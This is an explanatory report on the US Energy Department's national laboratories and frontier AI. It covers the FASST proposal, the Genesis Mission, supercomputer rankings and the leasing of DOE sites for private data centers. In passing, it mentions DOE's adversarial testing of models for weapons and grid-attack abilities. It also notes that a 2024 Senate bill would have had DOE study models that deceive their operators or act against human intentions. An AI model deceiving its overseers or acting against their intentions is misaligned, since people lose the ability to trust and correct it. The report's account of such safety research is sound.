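# The US National Laboratories and Frontier AI: Data Centers on Energy Department Land, FASST and the Genesis Mission

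## What the national laboratories are and why they left the frontier of AI computing

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for federal energy policy, building and maintaining the country's nuclear weapons, much of the country's research in the physical sciences, and cleaning up the sites where it once made weapons material. It owns 17 national laboratories and several large former nuclear-production sites. As late as 2019, the laboratories had the world's most powerful computers for artificial intelligence (AI), but companies have since built far larger ones. Since 2024, DOE has been trying to regain a place in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the computing that trains and runs them. It is offering land to private data-center developers, buying AI supercomputers for its laboratories, and building a shared AI platform for science.

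### The laboratories and who runs them

The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2021) divides the department's work into nuclear security, science, energy and environmental remediation, and the laboratories serve all four. The government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge during the Second World War to develop the atomic bomb. Others came later and work on particle physics, fusion, materials or the electric grid. The laboratories have accelerators, research reactors, very bright X-ray sources and supercomputers that few universities or companies could afford alone, and they let outside scientists use much of this equipment.

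Contractors operate 16 of the 17 laboratories. The government owns the land and equipment, and the staff work for a university, company or nonprofit. The government runs the remaining one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself, and the staff there include federal employees. Under the usual contract, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations. For example, the people who run DOE's supercomputers at Oak Ridge work for UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle. At Argonne, near Chicago, they work for an arm of the University of Chicago.

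This arrangement began as a way to hire people. Officials in the 1940s thought the civil service too rigid to recruit the scientists they needed, and contractors are still exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, as Gallo (2026) explains in a report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The 16 laboratories are legally classed as FFRDCs. According to Gallo, this status gives a laboratory access to sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor could not see. In return, it must stay objective and free of conflicts of interest, and it may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

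A contract runs for up to five years at first, and the agency can renew it in steps of up to five years after a review, so the relationships can last for decades. Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962. All 16 contracts in the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (July 2026) are cost-plus, meaning DOE reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee on top. A laboratory's operator therefore does not put its own money into a new supercomputer. Congress has to appropriate the money, or DOE has to find a partner to contribute some of it.

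Each laboratory reports to one of several DOE offices. The Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, oversees ten, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore. The nuclear energy office oversees Idaho National Laboratory, and the office for critical minerals and energy innovation oversees the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up former production sites, oversees one laboratory, at Savannah River in South Carolina.

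Three parts of the Energy Department share Oak Ridge. The laboratory belongs to the Office of Science, a neighboring weapons plant belongs to NNSA, and Environmental Management has its own contractor cleaning up the surrounding reservation. Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky, two former uranium-enrichment sites, have no national laboratory. The contractors on the July 2026 list maintain roads and utilities there or demolish old buildings. Oak Ridge is the only one of the three sites where a data center would be next door to some of the country's most experienced supercomputer operators.

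### One machine, many users

Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne are the largest machines that DOE opens to outside scientists. The main competition for time on them is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which accepts applicants from anywhere in the world, including companies. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026), which runs Frontier, reported that INCITE drew 143 proposals for 2026. Panels of scientists reviewed them over four months, staff at the two laboratories checked whether each team was technically ready, and a committee chose 75 projects. Those projects share 60 percent of the available time on Frontier, Aurora and a smaller Argonne machine.

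A second program receives another 10 to 30 percent of the computing time. Its rules let DOE take back part of any unused time twice during the award year and give it to someone else, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). Laboratory directors also allocate some time at their discretion, and teams often use it to test their software before they enter the main competition. The terms for 2027 are much the same, judging by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026). NNSA's El Capitan at Livermore is not part of this system because it is used mainly for classified weapons simulation, but many teams share that machine as well.

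Supercomputer time is measured in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour on one of the thousands of linked servers that make up a supercomputer. Robert Hager of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory won 1,000,000 node-hours on Aurora to predict the behavior of plasma in fusion reactors. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, according to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026), so the award equals about 94 hours, or four days, on the whole machine. In practice, a team usually spreads its hours over many smaller jobs through the year.

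A company training a frontier AI model, by contrast, can give a whole cluster to that one job for weeks or months without asking a review panel. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and all the chips must exchange results before each new adjustment. Using all of Aurora for 90 days would take about 23 million node-hours, nearly 18 times the largest single-machine award among the highlights that Oak Ridge published for 2026.

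Companies do not always devote their largest cluster to a single training run either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, found that the largest company machines between 2019 and 2025 had about ten times the computing performance that the largest training runs needed. Companies also need capacity for experiments and for serving customers. But they are free to commit most of a machine to one job for several months, which a laboratory normally is not. DOE could run Aurora that way, but it would have to end access for most of the 75 teams that use it.

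### Precision, exaflops and gigawatts

Announcements about these machines give speeds in exaflops (10^18 arithmetic operations per second) or, lately, zettaflops (10^21). Readers can't meaningfully compare these speeds without knowing the precision of the arithmetic, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number.

Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. Most scientific simulation needs it, since a model of a star or a warhead takes millions of small steps and rounding errors accumulate. Low precision means 16 bits or fewer, and one common 16-bit format keeps only two or three digits. That is enough for most AI training, because the many small corrections it consists of are already noisy. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and chip designers can fit many more low-precision arithmetic units on the same piece of silicon.

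The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations in double precision. Solving N equations takes roughly (2/3)N³ operations, and a machine's score is that count divided by the running time. Aurora's best run had 28.8 million equations, which required about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. At its score of 1.012 exaflops, that takes a little over four hours. In a companion test, the machine does most of the same calculation in low precision, then corrects the answer step by step until it is accurate to double precision.

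El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflops on the double-precision test and 16.7 on the mixed-precision test, about nine times as much on the same kind of problem, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, beats El Capitan in double precision with 2.198 exaflops but reaches only 7.92 in mixed precision, which puts it fourth, behind DOE's three largest machines. The mixed-precision ranking is the relevant one for AI, but the June headlines were about the double-precision ranking.

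Even 16.7 exaflops is a measured result on a real calculation. Vendors of AI systems more often quote a theoretical peak, the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed at 8 or even 4 bits. The zettaflop figures generally come from this kind of multiplication. Comparing a theoretical peak with a TOP500 score is close to meaningless.

Builders of AI data centers increasingly quote electric power instead, which does not depend on numerical precision. An IT-gigawatt is one billion watts delivered to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. A campus that needs 20 percent extra for overhead must draw 1.2 gigawatts to deliver one IT-gigawatt. The laboratory machines draw far less power. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists El Capitan at 29.7 megawatts, or about 0.03 gigawatts. With Frontier and Aurora, the total is 93 megawatts, so DOE's three largest machines together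 use less than a tenth of the power of a one-gigawatt campus.

### How the companies pulled ahead

The laboratories had the largest computers because for decades almost no one else wanted them. Weapons designers needed simulation, especially after the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, and so did fusion, climate and materials researchers. No company had a product that needed a single computer of that size. Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore, which both started work in 2018, used large numbers of graphics processors, which also suited neural networks very well. DOE therefore led in AI computing partly by accident, with machines it had bought for other purposes.

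Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives two main reasons why the lead passed to companies. First, companies found that large AI models could earn money, with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot as early examples. Better models then brought in users and investment, which paid for bigger clusters. Second, companies could buy chips designed for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, which have gained speed much faster than general-purpose processors. Meanwhile, Congress slightly reduced funding for the Office of Science's computing program, from $1.035 billion in 2022 to $1.016 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Epoch AI's data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, but governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do, so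 the private lead is probably larger than the data show.

The laboratories' own machines kept growing, and DOE never really fell behind in scientific computing. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that DOE machines held second, third and fourth place on the November 2026 TOP500 list. That list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) links the shortage to AI data centers taking the new hardware. Most company clusters never appear in the ranking, since entry is voluntary and their owners have little reason to stop work and run the test. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about who leads in AI, though a high place on it is good evidence of skill with large machines.

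### Landlord, operator, tester

DOE can take part in frontier AI in three ways, which its press releases tend not to distinguish. The first is as a landlord, leasing land to a company that finances, builds and operates its own data center. The lease determines what computing, if any, DOE gets in return. The second is as the owner and operator of a supercomputer at a laboratory, where the contractor's staff run the machine and DOE decides who may use it. DOE's role is less clear for some of the new machines. A March 2026 schedule from the DOE Office of Science (2026) lists one as a partnership with the chipmaker AMD and two others as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia, so it helps to check who paid for each machine and who gets its computing time.

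The Department of Energy (DOE) tests AI models that others have built. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page describes adversarial testing, in which specialists try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, with particular attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to cyberattacks on the power grid. For this work, DOE needs access to the model and people who know, for instance, which facts about a weapon are sensitive, but it does not need the largest computing cluster.

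These roles can conflict. OpenAI is a partner in DOE's science program, according to the Department of Energy, and plans a campus on DOE land. It also makes the kind of models that DOE's laboratories test. The conflict-of-interest rules that Gallo describes bind the laboratories, but they do much less to address conflicts that arise when the department itself collects rent.

The present effort began in 2024, when DOE proposed a public AI program called FASST. In July 2025 the department chose four sites for private data centers: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. It later added Portsmouth, where OpenAI plans its campus. In October 2025 DOE announced new AI machines for Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle, and for Oak Ridge, with AMD. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission, a program to double the productivity of American research within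 a decade by using AI. On February 12, 2026, DOE named 26 scientific and technical problems for the mission to work on (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). In June LineShine replaced El Capitan at the top of the TOP500 list of supercomputers. In November Lux, the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE, entered the list at number 14 (Roach, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026). By the end of 2026 DOE was calling its AI work "Super Intelligence", though the term does not imply superhuman ability.

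## FASST, the 2024 proposal for a public AI program

DOE began its return to frontier AI on May 7, 2024, when it announced FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). It published a roadmap that July. Under FASST, DOE would have owned and operated the computers, trained its own models on them, and tested AI for dangerous abilities. Congress never gave the program the money its supporters wanted, and the Genesis Mission replaced it after a change of administration.

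### The problem DOE wanted to solve

By 2024 the leading AI models were commercial products for general use, and DOE wanted models for scientific work. At the launch, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, the director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would work on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in, including DOE's national security missions.

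Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne and helped design FASST, argued for the program at greater length before a DOE advisory committee a few weeks later. According to AIP's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), Stevens said that American companies led in commercial AI, but that the government was investing too little in AI outside commerce and defense. He argued that companies would not train models on DOE's enormous scientific datasets because "they can't afford to do it".

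That last claim is hard to accept as it stands, since companies were already spending billions of dollars on AI. More plausibly, they had more profitable uses for their chips and staff, which would leave the same gap for the government to fill. The case for a government program is strongest for classified data, such as weapons data, which companies cannot use without the government's permission.

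### The four pillars

The Department of Energy promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024), but the release gives few specifics. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced six days before the roadmap, is more detailed. It instructs the energy secretary to act on the same four pillars.

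The first pillar was AI-ready data. The laboratories' instruments produce vast amounts of data, but much of it is not in a form models can learn from. DOE would have collected and cleaned these datasets, added important ones from outside the department, and distributed them with separate rules for classified material. Government, industry and scientific partners would have used the data to train and test models, according to Utility Dive's summary of a DOE fact sheet.

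The second was computing infrastructure and platforms. DOE would have bought energy-efficient AI supercomputers for classified and unclassified work, along with testbeds, which are smaller installations for trying out new chips and software. Stevens expected that building the FASST models could "completely consume" both Frontier and Aurora, so DOE would need more machines for other scientists to keep their access. About 200,000 researchers might use the finished models every day, and serving them would also take a lot of computing for as long as the models were in use.

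Under the third pillar, safe and trustworthy models, DOE would have built foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Stevens gave 11 examples, ranging from particle physics to the electric grid, and estimated that each would need around 100 people and the whole program about 2,000 additional staff. The bill would also have required DOE to study AI risks, including whether a model could write malware, deceive its operator, act on its own against human intentions or help someone design a nuclear weapon. Other federal agencies and private companies would have been able to use the resulting safety methods.

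The fourth pillar, applications, meant adapting the models to particular jobs in science, energy and national security. DOE's own programs and their industrial partners would have used the adapted models. DOE already had a small example from a project with Microsoft, in which AI helped find a battery material that uses 70 percent less lithium.

### What Congress did with the money

As introduced, the Senate bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The annual figure was more than twice the 2024 budget of the Office of Science's computing program. At least eight new AI centers at the laboratories would each have received at least $30 million a year, and a tenth of the money would have gone to education and training. Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories would cost taxpayers less than starting from scratch.

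An authorization is a law that sets up a program and usually states how much Congress may later give it, but it does not provide the money. DOE can spend only what Congress provides in a separate appropriation, which different committees write and Congress normally passes each year. Even if the bill had become law in its original form, Congress would still have had to appropriate the $2.4 billion in each of the five years.

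On November 21, 2024, the Senate energy committee sent the full Senate a rewritten version of the bill that kept the four pillars, the eight centers and a requirement to hire and train 500 researchers. It dropped the $2.4 billion authorization and the funding minimum for each center. The only money it still authorized was for counterintelligence reviews of foreign visitors to the laboratories. The committee issued no written report to explain the change.

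FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* shows no recorded vote on the Senate bill and no action after that day. The bill expired when the two-year Congress ended in January 2025. A House version from September 2024 would have authorized much less, $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* lists that version as defunct too.

DOE could still have received money for FASST through the annual budget, and it had asked for $455 million for AI projects in fiscal 2025, 53 percent more than it spent in 2023. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) reports that Senate appropriators recommended a new $100 million line for AI and machine learning and endorsed FASST by name. But Congress did not pass their bill. It settled the 2025 budget with a continuing appropriations act, according to a report for Congress (Holt, 2025), and such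 acts mostly carry the previous year's funding forward. In June 2025, a group of university researchers wrote that Congress had neither fully authorized nor funded FASST (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*).

### What DOE asked, and what people answered

While the bill was pending, and two months after publishing its roadmap, DOE was still asking the public basic questions about how to carry out the plan. Its request, published on September 12, 2024, had 16 questions on the four pillars, workforce and governance. DOE asked, for instance, which scientific data it should first convert into tokens, the small units that language models process. It also asked how to share out computing time for very large training runs, how to weigh the benefits of releasing models openly against the security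 risks, and what role partnerships with companies should play.

The original deadline for comments was November 11, 2024. In its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), the Department of Energy cited "overwhelming public interest" and reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, four weeks after a new administration took office.

Companies and advocacy groups generally liked FASST but disagreed about who should supply the computing. The Software and Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, wrote that DOE could not reach the planned scale without commercial computing. It recommended that DOE use several cloud providers, to avoid depending on one, and adopt common data standards across the laboratories. SIIA's members had an obvious interest in this advice, but its point about scale is consistent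 with Stevens's estimate that FASST could fill both of DOE's largest open machines.

Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) makes nearly the opposite case. The advocacy group, which works on technology policy, warned that relying on a few private firms could bring higher prices and worse quality. It also argued that the government needed its own AI experts to check companies' models independently. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, urged DOE to release its data and models publicly by default and to buy hardware from American startups where possible.

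Glenn Lockwood, a former DOE laboratory employee who had moved to the AI infrastructure industry, doubted that DOE could still influence the chip market. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or*, Lockwood (2024) pointed out that four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and that each bought more than DOE's computing programs could. A DOE order would not change what Nvidia builds, though it might still matter a great deal to a startup of the kind Mozilla had in mind.

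### Doubts about duplication, cost and control

Lockwood's more damaging objection was that DOE had not decided what it meant by a foundation model. In presentations, DOE promised models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but cited successful science models that had only a few billion and took a couple of hours to train. The Senate bill defined a foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude the science models Lockwood described.

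The choice matters because the two kinds of model need very different machines. Meta had trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 54 days on a cluster roughly in Frontier's class. Lockwood estimated that the same training would take at least three to six months using all of Frontier. A trillion-parameter model would take at least twice as long. Companies were already training models of that size, and Lockwood expected a large general model to beat a smaller language model that DOE had specialized for one field.

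Lockwood suggested that DOE train small models for particular sciences on its own data and synthetic data from companies' frontier models. This seems the better plan. It makes the data pillar more valuable and weakens the argument for buying computers large enough to train frontier models, although DOE would still need a lot of computing capacity if 200,000 researchers used its models daily.

Taufer and colleagues agreed that the government cannot and should not compete with private industry, but they wanted Congress to fund FASST in full. They argued that companies have little incentive to work on problems without a commercial payoff, or to give outsiders the computing needed to evaluate their models. They also warned against a one-time purchase of chips, because the machines would soon be obsolete and researchers would lack the training and support to use them.

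FASST had no agreed cost. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that the $455 million request was only a starting point and that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. If so, even the Senate's original $12 billion was too low. Kaushik also worried that a model trained on classified data from across DOE would give a foreign adversary a single target to attack. SIIA proposed privacy-enhancing technologies, which let developers train a model on several datasets without pooling them in one place.

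Supporters of FASST had goals for its governance that were hard to reconcile. Public Knowledge favored DOE because it is accountable to the public. Lockwood thought DOE's reviews and purchasing rules were too slow for AI, and recommended that it accept less oversight and more failed projects to move faster. Lockwood also proposed that outside AI experts help decide who received computing time. The Senate bill made the energy secretary responsible for preventing duplication among the eight centers, but it did not settle how much review a large training run should need.

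### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

FASST faded out after January 2025, and Lockwood now describes it as a historical program that Genesis has replaced. Its old address on DOE's website leads to a page titled *What is Super Intelligence? (SI)*, which does not name FASST. The page still includes much of the program's substance, including DOE's scientific data, its testing of models and a plan for an integrated computing platform.

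Two of the pillars gained a legal basis before the Genesis Mission existed. Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, enacted in July 2025, calls for AI-ready data from the laboratories and AI models trained on it. To implement it, the Department of Energy (2025) proposed a consortium with private partners that would prepare the data and develop "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The law requires DOE to make the models available to scientists through government, academic and private programs, including cloud services. This is closer to SIIA's recommendation than to a system running only on DOE's own machines.

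The Genesis Mission order then put the computing, models and data into one program. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap for automated laboratories, describes a platform that connects all three to robotic laboratory equipment. The table compares the two programs.

| | FASST (2024 proposal) | Genesis Mission (from November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cleaned DOE datasets for government, industry and scientists | Similar aim, with a public-private consortium to prepare laboratory data |
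| Computing | New DOE supercomputers and testbeds, dependent on new money from Congress | A platform linking laboratory machines, some of them from partnerships with chip and cloud companies |
| Models | Foundation models for science, energy and security | Foundation models for science and engineering |
| Safety | Part of the third pillar, with a separate risk program in the Senate bill | No equivalent pillar; DOE continues to test models for dangerous abilities |
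| Applications | Broad fields, with 11 example models from Stevens | 26 named challenges |
| Automated laboratories | A minor element | A central part of the platform and one of the 26 challenges |
| Workforce | 500 new researchers in the Senate bill | A separate public consultation in early 2026 |
| Legal basis | A bill that died in January 2025 | An executive order, plus the 2025 law for data and models |

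The data and model pillars changed least. Safety lost the most prominence. One of FASST's pillars had safety in its name, and the Senate bill would have required DOE to study AI that deceives its operators or acts against human intentions. DOE still lists adversarial testing, but describes it separately from the integrated platform.

FASST's request for public input included only one question on workforce training. In January 2026, DOE opened a consultation devoted to the subject for the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026) covers at least 13 questions, including how to expand training nationwide and what community colleges could contribute.

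The difference in legal basis helps explain why the Genesis Mission started and FASST did not. FASST's supporters tied its main expansion to a bill and a large new budget, so it stalled when Congress provided neither. The president could start the Genesis Mission by executive order, without Congress, and DOE could begin with laboratories, data and computers it already had. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it.

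## Leasing Energy Department land for data centers: the procedure and the first four chosen sites

FASST depended on Congress paying for new computers. Leasing land costs the government far less, because DOE acts only as the landlord and a private tenant pays for the buildings, chips and power. In 2025, DOE wanted the first of these campuses running by the end of 2027. By December 2026, it had picked developers for two of its first four sites, rejected the proposals for a third, and apparently chosen nobody for the fourth.

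### From Biden's order to a list of 16 sites

Under President Joe Biden, DOE had already invited companies to build carbon-free power plants on some of its cleanup and weapons sites, Exchange Monitor reported. Biden extended the idea to AI on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, with Executive Order 14141. Published in the Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) required the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites they could lease for a "frontier AI data center". The order defined this as one able to train a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

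The timetable was tight. The departments had until February 28 to find sites and until March 31 to invite proposals. Companies would get at most 30 days to reply, and the departments would announce winners by June 30. Leases would set a target of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full capacity by December 31, 2027.

Biden's order also required tenants to pay every cost, including the government's environmental reviews and the fair market value of the land. They would have to secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and a gas plant would count as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. Tenants would also have to follow security standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and sign an agreement to help the government's AI Safety Institute evaluate models developed or run at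 the site. They would give the government access to models built there for national-security work, at market rates or better.

The Trump administration kept the 2027 date. On April 3, 2025, DOE named 16 possible sites and published a request for information, a non-binding public consultation. DOE wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025).

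Eleven of the 16 were laboratory sites: Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Idaho, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton, Sandia, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. The other five were Paducah, Portsmouth, Savannah River, the Pantex weapons plant in Texas and a weapons-component factory in Kansas City. Savannah River also has a laboratory, though the site is best known for making plutonium.

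The Department of Energy (DOE) used the laboratories as a selling point. In *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), it offered companies a chance to work with on-site research facilities on power systems and next-generation data-center hardware. It also advertised existing energy infrastructure and faster permits for new power plants, including nuclear ones.

Several of the laboratory campuses could support only a small data center by 2025 standards. Data Center Dynamics reviewed the site descriptions and found that the Colorado laboratory could host about 100 megawatts. Princeton's campus had a total capacity of 100 megawatts. Without a new power source, Los Alamos was limited to 100 megawatts for all its supercomputing and AI, and its own upgraded computing center could use 70 of them. A hundred megawatts is plenty for a laboratory supercomputer but only a tenth of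 what a one-gigawatt campus needs. Argonne, by contrast, proposed a 1,000-megawatt "AI data park" on 110 acres near Chicago, with 2028 as an early target for operation.

### The permitting order and the choice of four sites

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the earlier order would have burdened projects with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the terms on protecting model weights and evaluating models, which were unrelated to DEI or climate. Any influence DOE still has over a tenant's AI work therefore depends on the terms it can negotiate into each lease.

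The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is much less specific about federal land. It directs the Energy and Interior Departments to offer suitable sites after consulting industry, but sets no number of sites, deadline or lease terms. Most of the order is about speeding up permits. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. A project can qualify for faster treatment if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or the energy secretary designates it.

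DOE chose Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River the next day. DOE's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) describes the four as well placed for large data centers, new power generation and other infrastructure. DOE did not compare them with the 12 sites it did not choose, though it said it was still evaluating other sites. It hoped to select partners by the end of 2025.

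### How a lease works

DOE could lease the land under existing law. The law firm Perkins Coie traces this authority to section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers leases of DOE real estate in general. The firm's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* adds that the Hall Amendment, part of the defense authorization act for 1994, also governs leasing at Paducah. The amendment lets DOE lease property it no longer needs at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring.

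A deal begins with a solicitation, in which DOE describes the land and invites proposals. It published four between September 8 and October 31, 2025. Companies could propose a data center together with its power supply, a data center that opens quickly and gets its own power plant later, or a power project alone. DOE preferred nuclear and geothermal energy but did not require either.

DOE then selects one or more proposals. According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), DOE and NNSA planned to judge them on technological readiness, financial viability and the applicant's plans for getting permits. A selected company wins only the right to negotiate a lease. Perkins Coie expected the negotiations to be complex and thought developers might not accept the government's terms.

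The lease itself comes in phases. For Idaho, DOE expected three periods, which McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, set out as follows:

1. Development takes 6 to 18 months. The tenant completes the design, gets its permits, raises the money and orders equipment with long delivery times.
2. Construction takes one to two years.
3. Operation lasts at least ten years, and DOE considers renewals after a formal review.

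After the lease ends, the tenant has a negotiated period to dismantle its equipment and restore the site. Phasing presumably suits both sides, because the developer gets control of a site before committing billions of dollars to construction, and DOE avoids handing over the land for decades to a company that may fail to find financing.

Environmental review and the power agreement both fall within the development period, and either can delay the rest of the work. Lenders will not want to finance a campus without a firm electricity supply. Perkins Coie considered grid connections and transmission access the biggest risk for large new power plants. A tenant has to arrange these with a utility because DOE cannot supply them.

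The tenant pays for nearly everything, including design, construction, operation and eventual removal. DOE offered no money through the solicitations, but it encouraged applicants to seek federal loans separately through its Loan Programs Office, so a project that DOE describes as private could still borrow from the government. Rent is mainly in cash, but McDonald and colleagues note that tenants could propose in-kind contributions and discuss providing computing resources. None of the four solicitations included a DOE purchase of computing.

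DOE offered less help with utilities than its April publicity suggested, and in Idaho it offered mostly land. At a September 2025 meeting, it told developers that Idaho tenants could not use its internal electricity network, federal water rights or fiber connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Tenants would have to buy water rights on the open market and either connect to a utility or build an off-grid power system.

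Most of these sites have decades of nuclear contamination, so developers need to know who is responsible for it. Perkins Coie advises bidders to consider that DOE offers the land "as is, where is", meaning that the tenant accepts its present condition and the risk that contamination will make construction slower or more expensive. The federal government still has to finish its own cleanup. At Paducah, DOE expects that work to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, including treatment of a large plume of contaminated groundwater, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Each lease would have to settle harder cases, such as a tenant's excavation spreading old contamination.

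### Environmental review and categorical exclusions

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of its actions before it takes them, and this includes granting a lease. The most thorough study is an environmental impact statement, which can take years. An agency can first do a shorter environmental assessment to decide whether it needs the full statement. It can skip both if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that an agency has already decided does not normally affect the environment significantly, such as routine building maintenance.

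Trump's July 2025 order is meant to bring more data-center work under these exclusions. It gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that might help, and NEPA allows agencies to adopt one another's. The order also told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new exclusions, which agencies may establish on "any sufficient basis". Under a separate provision, if federal loans and grants cover less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the government lacks the kind of control that would trigger a NEPA review. Because that provision is about financial assistance, it does not obviously help a company that needs to lease federal land.

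DOE told developers that it would apply categorical exclusions "liberally" at Idaho, according to Hogan Lovells. Perkins Coie, however, saw no sign in the solicitations of substantial exemptions from federal permitting, and warned that this could threaten the construction schedules. It added that the government had withdrawn its older NEPA regulations, leaving only DOE's new procedures to rely on.

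Exclusions from NEPA review are meant for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. An exclusion seems easy to defend for soil surveys or the first phase of a lease, when a tenant is mostly doing paperwork, but much harder to defend for a one-gigawatt data center with gas-fired power plants. If DOE excluded an entire campus, opponents would have a good argument to take to court, and a lawsuit could take more time than the exclusion saved. Perkins Coie lists the National Historic Preservation Act and the Superfund law on contaminated sites among the laws that would still apply to an excluded project.

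### Savannah River

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina covers 310 square miles and produced about 36 tonnes of plutonium between 1953 and 1988. NNSA, which handled the solicitation, offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres (NNSA, 2025). According to Perkins Coie, NNSA expected to lease only 250 to 450 acres. Proposals were due on December 5, 2025.

On July 20, 2026, NNSA selected the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. Amentum proposes a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of on-site generation, fueled at first by natural gas and later by nuclear energy. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) names the data-center company DC BLOX as a partner.

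The site has little power of its own for a project of this size. Perkins Coie lists a 20-megawatt biomass plant and two 75-megawatt solar farms under development, for a total of 170 megawatts. The gas plant is therefore essential to opening the data center. The nuclear part is much less certain, and NNSA did not name a reactor design or a date in its July announcement.

Amentum's selection is a fairly early step. NNSA (2026) stressed that it is not a final lease award and that any agreement depends on negotiations, permits, safety and security evaluations and other federal approvals.

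### Paducah

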